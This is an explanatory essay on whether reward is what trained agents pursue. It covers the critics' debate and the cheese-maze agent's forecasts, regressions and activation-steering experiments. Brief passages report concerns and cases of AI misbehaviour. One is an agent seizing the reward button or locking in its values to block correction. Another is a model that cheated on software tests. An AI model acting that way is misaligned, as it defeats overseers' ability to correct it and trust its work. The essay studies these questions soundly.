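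Even if Turner is right that trained agents do not pursue reward, they may not be safe. Pope remarked that an AI with no interest in reward would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from changing its values. Byrnes agreed that foresight could keep an agent from becoming addicted to reward, but worried that the same foresight would let the agent lock in its values before its designers had got them right.

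### Agents that plan or learn while they run

A *model-based* method plans using either learned predictions of what actions lead to or rules it is given. *Model-free* methods such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the policy directly. On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note saying that *Reward is not the optimization target* addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting. The 2022 text had made the broader claim that the key lessons probably held in general, though the choice of method might affect which values an agent acquires.

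The narrower claim clearly does not cover planners such as PlaNet, which search for actions with high predicted reward. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, is defined to maximize reward, although Turner doubts that any real training process approaches it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that these exceptions include the systems people should worry about, since highly capable AI will surely plan and search. He and Turner disagreed over AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions it cannot follow to the end. Turner thought most of its strength came from the network, which might have learned to value something that accompanied winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that deeper search corrects these errors until only the game's actual result matters.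 Such programs readily sacrifice pieces or territory when that makes a win more certain.

Ordinary games cannot settle the disagreement, because reward and winning are the same thing in them. Changing the scoring rule after training would separate the two. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches finished positions, AlphaZero would follow the new rule at once. Earlier in the game, it would still rely on what its network had learned under the old rule. So both descriptions fit parts of its play, and Gwern's fits more of it as the search gets deeper.

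Gwern also challenged the claim within the model-free setting. In one example, a machine has two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input and is trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right lever, so reward is not the target of this policy. The same method is then used to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This network receives its past rewards as input, and the levers are swapped repeatedly during training. Even with its weights frozen, it pulls the old lever perhaps five times without reward and then switches. The model-free method has therefore produced a policy that itself learns from reward.

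The example of the swapping levers shows that model-free training can produce more than fixed habits. The trained network is not quite a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task and the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. An agent that sees its reward also does not always use it. The agent in the experiment with coloured spheres did not, but its training had never required it to track reward. Training with the swapping levers did, which fits Chan's expectation that varied training favours attention to reward.

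### The people who design the training

Researchers can partly control the limits on exploration that Turner relies on. In May 2023, another critic on LessWrong pointed out that researchers who develop reinforcement learning methods do pursue reward, since they judge a method largely by how much reward its policies get. If a policy misses reward because it explores too little, they have good reason to improve its exploration. The critic agreed with Turner that current training need not produce a system that acts to maximize reward, but he predicted that Dreamer, a model-based method whose developers had focused on obtaining reward, would produce a more reward-maximizing maze agent than the one Turner's group had studied.

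Turner thought this human selection was probably too weak to make policies care about reward. He gave a similar answer when Chan suggested that developers who stop training once a second measure looks good are in effect selecting for both measures. The second measure is never used to update the weights. Picking the best of 12 training runs provides at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of selection, which is very little compared with the millions of updates within each run.

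Byrnes noted that developers do not want reward hacking and will change their methods to avoid it. Developers can therefore select against reward-seeking if they notice it. A policy that exploits the reward and also looks good to developers would survive both training and their selection.

### What survives, and for which methods

Chan likes a comparison he credits to Rohin Shah, who led the study with the coloured spheres. It likens the view that agents maximize reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's view that reward shapes an agent as a chisel would to general relativity. The first view is wrong in places but good enough for most purposes. It does predict fairly well how an agent will perform on tasks like those in its training. But physicists know when Newtonian mechanics fails, and nobody has a similar rule for when an agent's behaviour will depart from maximizing reward. Such departures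 are most likely in unfamiliar situations, which matter most for safety.

Turner's claim about what reward does in training holds for any method that uses reward to compute local changes to a network. Several critics said they already knew this. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) already contained the basic point, according to one of its co-authors, and Chan remembered people explaining policy gradients this way around 2016. Chan thought the real mistake was to assume that a policy that training has *optimized for* reward is *optimal for* reward. Turner found this mistake still common. In a retrospective under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a talk presenting reinforcement learning agents as reward maximizers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed.

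How much of the forecast survives depends on the training method.

| Training method | What reward does | Case for expecting the agent to pursue reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration over every situation | Sets the values by which the agent chooses | Proved, but only practical in small environments |
| Planning by predicted reward, as in PlaNet | Trains the predictor that scores plans | Strong, since the system searches for predicted reward |
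| Search with a learned evaluator, as in AlphaZero | Trains the evaluator and scores finished games | Disputed, and stronger with deeper search |
| Policy gradient on a narrow task, with reward hidden from the agent, as in CoinRun | Scales the weight updates | Weak, since many other aims fit the training equally well |
| Policy gradient on changing tasks, with reward visible, as with the levers | Scales the updates and informs the agent as it acts | Moderate, since training can favour agents that track reward |
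| Policy gradient on a pretrained language model | Scales the updates | Open, since the model may already have the concept of reward |

Turner became less interested in predicting which shards a policy network will form. He came to expect that the most important AI systems would be language models with tools and supporting software, rather than networks that are themselves agents. Such language models are also the hardest case for the forecast.

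Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked the essay among the best of its year, withdrew his review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agreed that people should not assume agents will optimize reward. But he thought some forms of reward-seeking were very likely, citing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on software tests. Turner disputed this kind of evidence in December 2025.

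## A maze agent's behaviour and the predictions made about it

The agent that Turner's group studied in early 2023 is much simpler than a language model. Its only input is a picture of a maze, and it was rewarded in training only for reaching a piece of cheese. Turner invited forecasts of its behaviour before his group published any results, so some of what people expected is on record.

### An agent trained to find cheese

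*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same task, traces the idea to Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 proposed a navigation task in which a goal's usual location could become a proxy for the goal. Langosco and colleagues built such a task by modifying a maze game from Procgen, the collection of video games that also includes CoinRun. The agent appears as a mouse in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. The mazes range from 3 to 25 squares across and have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. In the first version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

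They then weakened the link between the corner and the cheese by training 15 networks with different cheese regions. Network n was trained with the cheese on any free square in the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Turner's group mostly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It receives a 64×64-pixel image of the entire maze and can move in four directions or stay put. It has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current image.

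Langosco and colleagues trained these networks with PPO on 100,000 mazes over 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the fifth network reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

An agent that went to the corner square and stopped would have missed most of the cheese in this training, so Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that their agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese region was quite large. Turner had watched videos of the trained agents before considering any experiments of his own. His team knew without shard theory that this agent would sometimes leave the cheese behind, but when it would do so and why were still open questions.

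### Forecasts before the results

Turner's 2022 forecast about a maze with a red exit applies fairly naturally to this maze, if the corner replaces the right-hand side and the cheese replaces the exit.

On 1 March 2023, Turner posted a more detailed questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under his online name TurnTrout. He asked readers to put probabilities on dozens of statements about the network. He said each member of his team had recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight. He promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and to include the team's own answers in a retrospective.

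Five sets of public answers addressed what kind of goals the network had. The last three columns were meant to add up to 100%.

| How the forecaster pictured the agent | Team will conclude that it combines a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking part | One objective that it plans over | Several goals, each active in some contexts | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the top right, but turns to cheese within about five squares | 65% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
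| Spreads information outward from the cheese and the mouse, with rules of thumb such as "corner first" | No number | 0.5% | No number | 99% |
| Has image filters that push it out of the bottom left and pull it to the top right | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Goes straight to the top-right square, then mills around | 60% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Gets stuck between the corner and the cheese | 85% | 80% | 15% | 5% |

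The forecaster in the first row had discussed the team's results with them, but tried to answer as if that conversation had not happened. The forecaster in the last row had recently worked on a related Procgen agent that collects keys. It is unclear whether all five wrote their predictions before the results came out on 11 March. Another reader certainly did, because they commented under the results to ask for the figures that would settle their earlier prediction.

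Everyone who gave a number in the first column thought the team would probably find a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. This includes the forecaster who put 80% on a single objective and expected the agent to end up in an "awkward nash equilibrium" between the two places. This forecaster's two answers are hard to reconcile, unless they thought the team would mistake a single objective for two. The question allows for this because it asks what the team will conclude. The forecaster in the second row left that question blank and told the team to conclude what it wanted.

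These answers only weakly support shard theory in particular. People reasoning from the training set-up or the type of network commonly expected the agent to be pulled in two directions. The description closest to shard theory, several goals that are each active in some contexts, averaged only 34% among the four people who rated it.

On the layout of the maze, this forecaster gave a 70% probability that, after controlling for other distances, the agent is more likely to take cheese that is close in a straight line, and 73% that the same is true of cheese that is few steps away. The forecaster who had talked with the team also expected straight-line distance to matter, but thought the number of steps would not. That view came largely from how convolutional networks process images.

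### Grading the team's own predictions

Ten days later, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published the first results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). They wrote that they had used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance would have an effect, and that testing for it was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project. They again promised a post reviewing their predictions, but it seems never to have appeared.

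The claim about straight-line distance is plausible, and the questionnaire shows that the team had singled out this factor before publishing. But the team did not publish the probability it had assigned to the effect or the predictions that failed. One reader, commenting on the questionnaire, asked whether the team had also written down what it would conclude if a given assumption turned out to be false. The reader warned that a team could otherwise explain away a wrong prediction while keeping its favourite assumptions. A published review of the predictions could have addressed this concern.

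Many of the public forecasts also went ungraded. Turner admitted that his team had no answers to some of the questions, and that he had included some to keep readers from guessing what the team had found. The reader who asked for figures had been 75% confident that the agent would struggle to find cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners of very large mazes, but Turner did not have the success rate for those corners.

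Another set of ungraded questions asked how often the agent would take the step rated highest by its *critic*, a part of the network that PPO trains to estimate future reward. Turner connected this to his argument about reward, since an agent whose steps differ from those its critic rates highest can hardly be choosing by the critic's estimates. The March post left this analysis for later. Langosco and colleagues had already found such a mismatch in CoinRun, where the critic gave the highest value to being next to the wall at the end of the level. When they made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which showed that the agent's policy and its critic had learned different proxies from the same reward.

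### What the agent did at the fork

In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's path doesn't show whether it is pursuing the cheese or the corner. The team therefore concentrated on mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the two diverge. The agent reached the cheese in about 70% of these mazes. In most of the others, it headed for the corner, once after coming within three squares of the cheese.

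In certain mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team had expected two goals and at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but by March it had decided that this was a mistake and that the agent's goals were richer than those two. This makes the forecasts harder to score, because a network with a cheese goal, a corner goal and something else could count either as having several contextual goals or as "something stranger".

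To find out what decided the agent's choice, the team used *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Here the outcome was whether the agent reached the cheese, and the formula is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a distance in the maze, and the coefficients b are the values that best fit the observed outcomes. A negative coefficient means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger and the others stay the same.

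In the March post, the team fitted the formula to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. Using four distances, it predicted the outcome correctly 83.3% of the time, whereas always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese would have been right 69.1% of the time. A later paper with the same title, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), left out mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, where the agent had been trained to find it. This left 5,239 mazes and a baseline of 71.4%, and a regression on three of the four distances was 82.4% accurate. The regressions made about 46% fewer errors than the baseline in the post and 38% fewer in the paper. The agent's choice depends heavily on the layout of the maze, though much of it remains unexplained.

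| Distance | Coefficient in the post | Coefficient in the paper | Sign in 13 of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | −0.577 | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |
| Decision square to top-right corner, straight line | +1.326 | Dropped | Not tested |

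The distance from the cheese to the top-right square was the strongest predictor of whether the agent reached the cheese. In one maze, the agent went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares for cheese farther from the corner. Heat maps of 10,000 mazes showed the same pattern. The agent always found cheese within the top-right 5×5 squares, and it succeeded less often the farther the cheese was from them.

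The team attributed this to the agent's history of reward. During training, every successful move towards cheese happened when the cheese was near the top right, so a drive for cheese should be strongest in mazes like those. This is a reasonable application of shard theory, but many accounts of learning would predict the same result, since a network is usually most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data.

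### Why straight-line distance mattered

The effect of straight-line distance came closer to separating shard theory from a rival. Suppose the agent assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounted each by the number of steps needed to get there. It would choose the cheese when

γ^c · V(cheese) > γ^k · V(corner).

Here c and k are the numbers of steps to the cheese and the corner, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95, cheese with a value of 10 that is 12 steps away has a discounted value of about 5.4, and a corner with a value of 8 that is 15 steps away has one of about 3.7, so the agent takes the cheese. It would do the same whether the cheese 12 steps away was just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze, because the formula does not include straight-line distance.

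A contextual drive to reach the cheese could be sensitive to straight-line distance. During training, cheese that the agent was about to reach was usually also close to it in the picture, so reinforcement could have tied the drive to that distance. The team therefore took an effect of straight-line distance, after controlling for the number of steps, as evidence for shard theory and against "classic" reasoning about discounted reward.

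The effect would be evidence against an agent that measures paths accurately and discounts two fixed values. A network that measures paths poorly could produce the same effect with a single fixed goal. Convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring parts of an image, so tracing a long, winding path takes many more layers than detecting that two objects are close together. Such a network might use closeness in the image as a rough guide to path length. The forecaster who expected straight-line distance to matter because of the network's architecture correctly predicted the effect without shard theory, but wrongly expected the number of steps not to matter.

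The team itself suggested a utility function that might explain the two strongest effects. Under it, the agent gains some value at each step for being close to the top right and a fixed amount for touching the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be attractive because the agent expects to keep collecting value there afterwards. The team doubted that this model would fit the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair try. It also acknowledged that one cannot tell from choices at the decision square alone whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through the maze or follow one complicated but constant standard, which is how the first of Chan's theses distinguishes shards from a utility function.

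### How well the effects held up

Dan Braun, who read the March post, warned that the distances were correlated with one another. When two measurements rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression, and the estimated effect of one may have the wrong sign. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so the warning applied to the most interesting result.

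Mini and colleagues responded with a much more thorough analysis. They started with 11 measurements and found six that beat the baseline on their own. They then ran regressions on 2,000 random divisions of the data and kept the three distances whose coefficients never changed sign. Accuracy with all three was 82.4%. It fell to 75.9% without the distance between the cheese and the top-right square, to 81.9% without the number of steps to the cheese, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance. Each test set contained about 1,048 mazes, so including the straight-line distance added roughly seven correct predictions.

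By this measure, the number of steps contributed no more than the straight-line distance, but there is better evidence that steps affect the agent. The researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. Longer paths would lower the agent's success rate even if its tendency to seek the cheese stayed the same, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that takes the right step 98% of the time completes a path of 10 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but a path of 30 steps only about 55% of the time. This can't explain the result, because the researchers measured only the probability of the first move at the decision square. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

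The straight-line effect also failed a replication. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance from the three-factor regression did not reduce accuracy, although the team reproduced its other findings. Turner reported the failure in the comments under the March post and said he did not know why it happened. The paper is less forthcoming. It advises more caution about the straight-line effect than about the effect of steps, but it also says that the team's conclusions held on another dataset of 10,000 mazes. The paper gives the coefficient for straight-line distance in the six-factor regression as +0.523, while the team's earlier analysis has −0.523. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since the paper's text says that the sign never changed.

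Mini and colleagues also ran the three-factor regression on the other networks, with about 550 mazes each. They left out the first two, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, leaving 13. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the top-right square had negative coefficients in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, though very close to zero in two of those. It was exactly zero in the third, eleventh and twelfth networks and positive in the fourteenth. Their type of regression sets a coefficient to zero when it contributes too little, so with such a small sample, the effect in those three networks might be weak rather than absent. Still, the prediction about straight-line distance, which best separated shard theory from simple discounting, has the least reliable support of the three.

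The fourth distance was from the decision square to the top-right corner. The team expected the agent to pursue the cheese less when this distance was large, because the situation would be unlike those in which it had found cheese. To their surprise, the four-factor regression showed that it pursued the cheese more. The forecaster who answered the questions about layout had given the result the team expected a probability of only 35%.

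A reader commented under the March post that if the agent is less likely to go for cheese that takes more effort to reach, it should also be less likely to go for a corner that does, and so more likely to choose the cheese. The discounting formula implies this, because a larger k lowers the value of the corner. On this factor, then, the simple rival predicted the observed sign and the team's reasoning from shard theory did not. But the result gives the rival little support, because the coefficient was unstable. On its own, the distance to the corner predicted slightly worse than the baseline, and the team concluded that its apparent influence was a statistical artifact.

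### Whether the result refutes selection for reward

Turner thought the maze agent also refuted the common view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that earn the most reward. On this view, the network's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some solutions more easily than others, matter only for breaking ties. Langosco and colleagues had produced a clear example of a tie. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines had earned the same reward in training, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

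In the 5×5 training, only going to the corner would have earned less reward than going to the cheese, because the agent would often have missed the reward. Turner argued that the network should have become a pure cheese-seeker if reward always took priority over inductive biases. Instead, it learned several goals, some of which would not have maximized reward on their own. He wrote that this "falsifies the extremely confident versions" of the view that training selects very strongly for reward-maximizing goals.

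Another commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" and thought it was already clear that inductive biases do more than break ties. If they only broke ties, the commenter argued, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its data, and hardly anyone predicts that. In the maze experiment, a network could have earned full reward by memorizing the route through each of the 100,000 training mazes, without learning to solve mazes.

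Part of the disagreement is about what training selects. The fifth network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy as a whole was close to the best possible. In those mazes, heading for the top right and turning to the cheese once it is near works about as well as seeking the cheese from the start. The result is therefore compatible with very strong selection for *policies* that earn reward, but it counts against the idea that such selection must give the policy a single *goal* that would earn the most reward if pursued alone. Turner worded his argument in terms of goals, and it works against that idea.

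The commenter was probably right that few people held the extreme version. Langosco and colleagues came closest, but they were only mildly surprised that an imperfect proxy survived. The critics of *Reward is not the optimization target* had defended a weaker claim. Chan expected imperfect proxies to lose out as training becomes broader, and the 15 networks fit that expectation fairly well. The larger the region in which the cheese had appeared during training, the better the agents did when it could be anywhere. The change was gradual, however, and according to Turner even the network trained with cheese in the top-right 15×15 squares, which cover many of the mazes entirely, sometimes went to the corner instead.

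## Changing the maze agent's goals from inside the network

The agent's choices at the decision square could come from several context-dependent drives or from a single complicated, fixed standard. Turner's group therefore looked inside the network for whatever produced these choices and altered it while the agent ran, without changing the weights. If the agent has separate drives for cheese and the corner, an experimenter should be able to weaken the cheese drive without affecting the other.

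### Subtracting the cheese

In January 2023, Turner borrowed his first idea from other researchers' work on a "truth vector". The group gave the network two pictures of a maze, identical except that only one contained cheese. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network for each picture and subtracted one set from the other to get what they called the *cheese vector*.

In the March post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team explained the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations at that point. With cheese in the picture they are (1, 3), and without it they are (0, 2), so the cheese vector is

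(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

At every step, the researchers subtract this vector from the activations and let the network finish its computation. On the starting square this must work, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives (0, 2), exactly what the network would have computed without cheese. But they compute the vector only once for each maze, with the agent on the starting square, and reuse it as the agent moves. If the activations a few squares later are (4, 1), the network continues from (3, 0), which may not be what any picture of a maze would produce, with or without cheese.

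The real cheese vector has 32,768 numbers. In 100 test mazes, subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent usually headed for the top right instead. Random numbers of a similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than damage the network.

Turner then tried the method on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. He had avoided looking at their results and had recorded an 80% probability that the subtraction would plainly work on at least seven. It worked on every network that goes out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the second, which rarely does so, and messy for the fourteenth. He judged the results by eye from examples, but he published both the forecast and its outcome, which his team had not done for its forecasts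 about behaviour. The forecast was about the technique, so its success is only weak evidence about shard theory.

### Channels that follow the cheese

At this point in the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Each channel works like a coarse map of the picture, in which each number depends mostly on what is near the matching place in the maze.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values everywhere else. When he set the whole channel to zero, the agent sought cheese slightly but reliably less across dozens of mazes, and otherwise behaved as before. The team moved the cheese around, watched how the channels' values changed, and identified 11 channels that visibly follow the cheese's position.

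If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the rest of the maze they come from should be irrelevant. The team tested this by *resampling*, running the network on a second maze and copying the values of the 11 channels from there into the run on the first. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the agent should behave as before; otherwise, it should act as though the cheese had moved to its location in the second maze.

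The October paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports this test on 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from mazes with cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% result is stronger than it looks, because a new location often lies in the same direction from the decision square, or so far from the corner that the agent would ignore cheese there anyway. The 11% means the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

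A second measure is less favourable. The team averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels copied from the second maze | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered for the chosen channels and not for the others. But copying from a maze with cheese in the same place, which should have changed nothing, caused about 70% as much change as copying from a maze with cheese in a random place. Turner had expected a clearer result. The team suspected that it had picked channels with unusually large influence in general, and that the average obscured a few important changes among many trivial ones. The second point is a good reason to give more weight to the figures for the decision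 square, where the agent has to choose.

### Moving the target

Turner had a hunch that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the agent, but he forgot to write down a prediction before trying it. He set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a strength the team had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The agent often ignored the cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the changed activation.

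To measure this *retargeting*, the team took the cheese out of the mazes and scored each possible target by the formula

P = [ π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t).

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target, and each π is the probability that the agent takes the correct step at that point. The score is a kind of average probability per step, so a target does not score lower just because it is far away. On 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all squares when the team edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when it edited all 11 channels.

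These scores reflect the probability of each correct step, not how often the agent reaches the target. An agent that took each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695, about 2.6% of the time, though it might still reach the target after some wrong turns. It is more useful to compare the scores with those of the unedited agent. Editing the most effective channels raised the score for targets at every distance from the agent's usual route.

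Putting real cheese on the target square raised the score more than any edit did. The team concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking parts that the team had not found. That may be true, but the edits may also have worked less well because they poorly imitated the effect of real cheese, which changes a whole patch of numbers in each channel.

Retargeting works best near the path from the bottom left to the top right, and it gets worse farther from it. In reply to a reader, Turner estimated offhand that changing about 11 activations could send the agent to the top left corner of the largest mazes 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. The evidence on maze size is inconsistent. In March the team thought from a few examples that larger mazes were easier, but its later measurements showed retargeting getting worse as mazes grew.

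The failures resemble the agent's ordinary behaviour. When the team copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the top right. The edit seems to change where the cheese appears to be, while the rest of the network still determines whether the agent pursues it there.

### Vectors that work in one direction

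Adding the cheese vector, instead of subtracting it, did not change how likely the agent was to turn towards the cheese, even though the agent still missed the cheese in many mazes and so could have sought it more often.

A member of the team told Turner that he should have more than one vector if the method was any good. Turner had looked for others in January and failed. He tried again in March, and gave his first attempt a 30% chance of working. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more drawn to the corner when an open path led to the very top right of the picture. Turner took the activations for a maze with such a path and subtracted the activations for the same maze without it. Adding this *top-right vector* drew the agent to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped in a dead end farther down.

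Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner wrote, "I wish I knew why." When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The top-right vector also worked at a wide range of strengths. In one maze, adding half the vector had a slight effect, adding five times the vector still produced sensible behaviour, and the agent started choosing useless moves only at twenty times.

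Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector might signal to the later layers that there is nothing at a certain place in the picture. Adding it might signal that there is definitely cheese there, which would be redundant if the network already detects the cheese. If this explanation is right, the vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that the vector does transfer when the two cheese positions are within about two squares of each other. Subtracting the vector should also have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The resulting behaviour was identical in many mazes but clearly different in a few, so the explanation is incomplete.

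The same reasoning could explain the top-right vector, though Turner did not make this argument. Ordinary mazes have no open path to the extreme top right, so the signal that the vector adds would normally be absent, and subtracting the vector would have nothing to remove. The network's design makes this more plausible, because the next group of layers begins by replacing negative numbers with zero. Pushing an activation from zero to below zero therefore has little effect there, although negative numbers can get through by another route.

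The team suggested instead that the network has a priority for going to the top right and that adding the vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower that priority, but it does not appear to. The vector also seems to depend on positions in the image. When Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the agent went competently to the middle. The small maze filled only part of the image, so the vector may have encoded where that maze's top right corner had been.

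An artificial signal should also attract the agent when there is no cheese to make it redundant. The retargeting experiments come close to testing this because the team removed the cheese before taking measurements. The agent did go towards many of the edited locations.

These asymmetries don't hold for all neural networks. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes written out as text. They found internal features representing passages between squares. Switching on the feature for a missing passage changed the agent's route more reliably than switching off the feature for an existing one. In the cheese experiment, by contrast, the edit that worked was removing the signal that cheese was present. Whether a network responds better to additions or removals evidently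 depends on how it stores and uses the information.

### A location signal or a drive

The team had described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the March post asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change how much the agent wants the cheese.

The experiments mostly favour the reader's description.

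| Intervention | Result | Expected if it edits the cheese's apparent location? | Expected if it edits the strength of a drive for cheese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent mostly ignores the cheese | Yes | Yes |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect | Yes, since the cheese is already visible | No, since the agent often ignores cheese |
| Subtract a cheese vector from a maze with cheese elsewhere | Usually no effect | Yes | No |
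| Raise one activation in channel 55 | Agent often goes to the matching place | Yes | No, since it should still aim for the real cheese |
| Set channel 55 to zero | Agent seeks cheese slightly less | Yes | Yes |

Turner did not dispute that the channel carries a location. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole chain of computations that draws the agent towards some part of the maze, normally the part with the cheese. Under that definition, changing where the agent represents the cheese as being is one way to change the motivation. He added that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, so a researcher who examines those parts separately should expect to be unsure where the motivation is.

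This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes the finding less striking. On this definition, a satnav's stored address would be part of its motivation to drive there. The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs was a practical way to control an agent. It might steer a simple maze-solver, the reader argued, but it would not reliably control a clever agent with complicated plans, because nobody could work out which false belief would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The team replied that such control was not the main purpose of the project, which was meant to reveal how learned motivations are built.

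Several channels carry the cheese's location, and Grietzer replied that he thought each one set off a slightly different computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. If he is right, the drives are in the later layers, and the 11 channels feed information into them. Some evidence supports this. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. An analysis by Ulisse Mini, another member of the team, also indicated that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. But the team admitted that it did not yet understand how those layers use any of the channels.

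Another reader proposed a way to find where perception ends in the network. Subtracting the cheese from the original pixels must work, because it would erase the cheese from the picture. Researchers could then repeat the subtraction at each later layer until it stopped working. By that layer, the agent would have already begun to plan its moves.

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) found a limit to what vectors of this kind can capture. They trained a simple network without memory to reach a goal by either of two routes, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. They then built a vector by subtracting the average activations on the lower route from those on the upper one. With the vector added, the network took the upper route about 41% of the time. At the fork, the network's input and activations are the same whichever route it is about to take, so the vector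 can only reflect differences between the inputs it receives after choosing.

Turner's maze agent has no memory either, so the cheese vector had to come from a difference between two pictures. Subtracting one picture's activations from the other's cannot separate perception of the cheese from a drive to reach it, because the sight of cheese may already have activated part of that drive by the middle of the network. Poupart and colleagues used a vector based on the REINFORCE formula, applied to the activations instead of the weights. It raised the use of the upper route to 82% without changing what the network saw. This is closer to editing a preference, although a crude push towards moving up might have the same effect in such a small world.

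Belief and desire are easiest to tell apart in an agent that can use the same knowledge for different purposes. Someone who knows where the fridge is will go there when hungry and walk past it when full. In training, the maze agent's only use for the cheese's location was to reach the cheese. Researchers could test the distinction better on an agent that sometimes has to seek the cheese and sometimes has to avoid it, by checking whether the same channels track the cheese in both cases.

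### The search for separable shards

When a reader asked what the project had to do with shard theory, Turner answered that his team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He meant that the agent has several context-dependent goals made of smaller parts that researchers can alter separately. He also credited shard theory with inspiring the work, saying he would not have tried the project or its interventions without it. But the theory had not predicted that subtracting activations would make an agent ignore cheese, and the original idea came from elsewhere.

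The best evidence for separate parts is that the team could suppress the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner independently. But an experimenter could also do this to an agent with a single fixed formula that weighs cheese against closeness to the corner, by altering the information about one and not the other. To support shards in particular, researchers would need to find that the two pulls stay separate after the network has registered what is in the maze.

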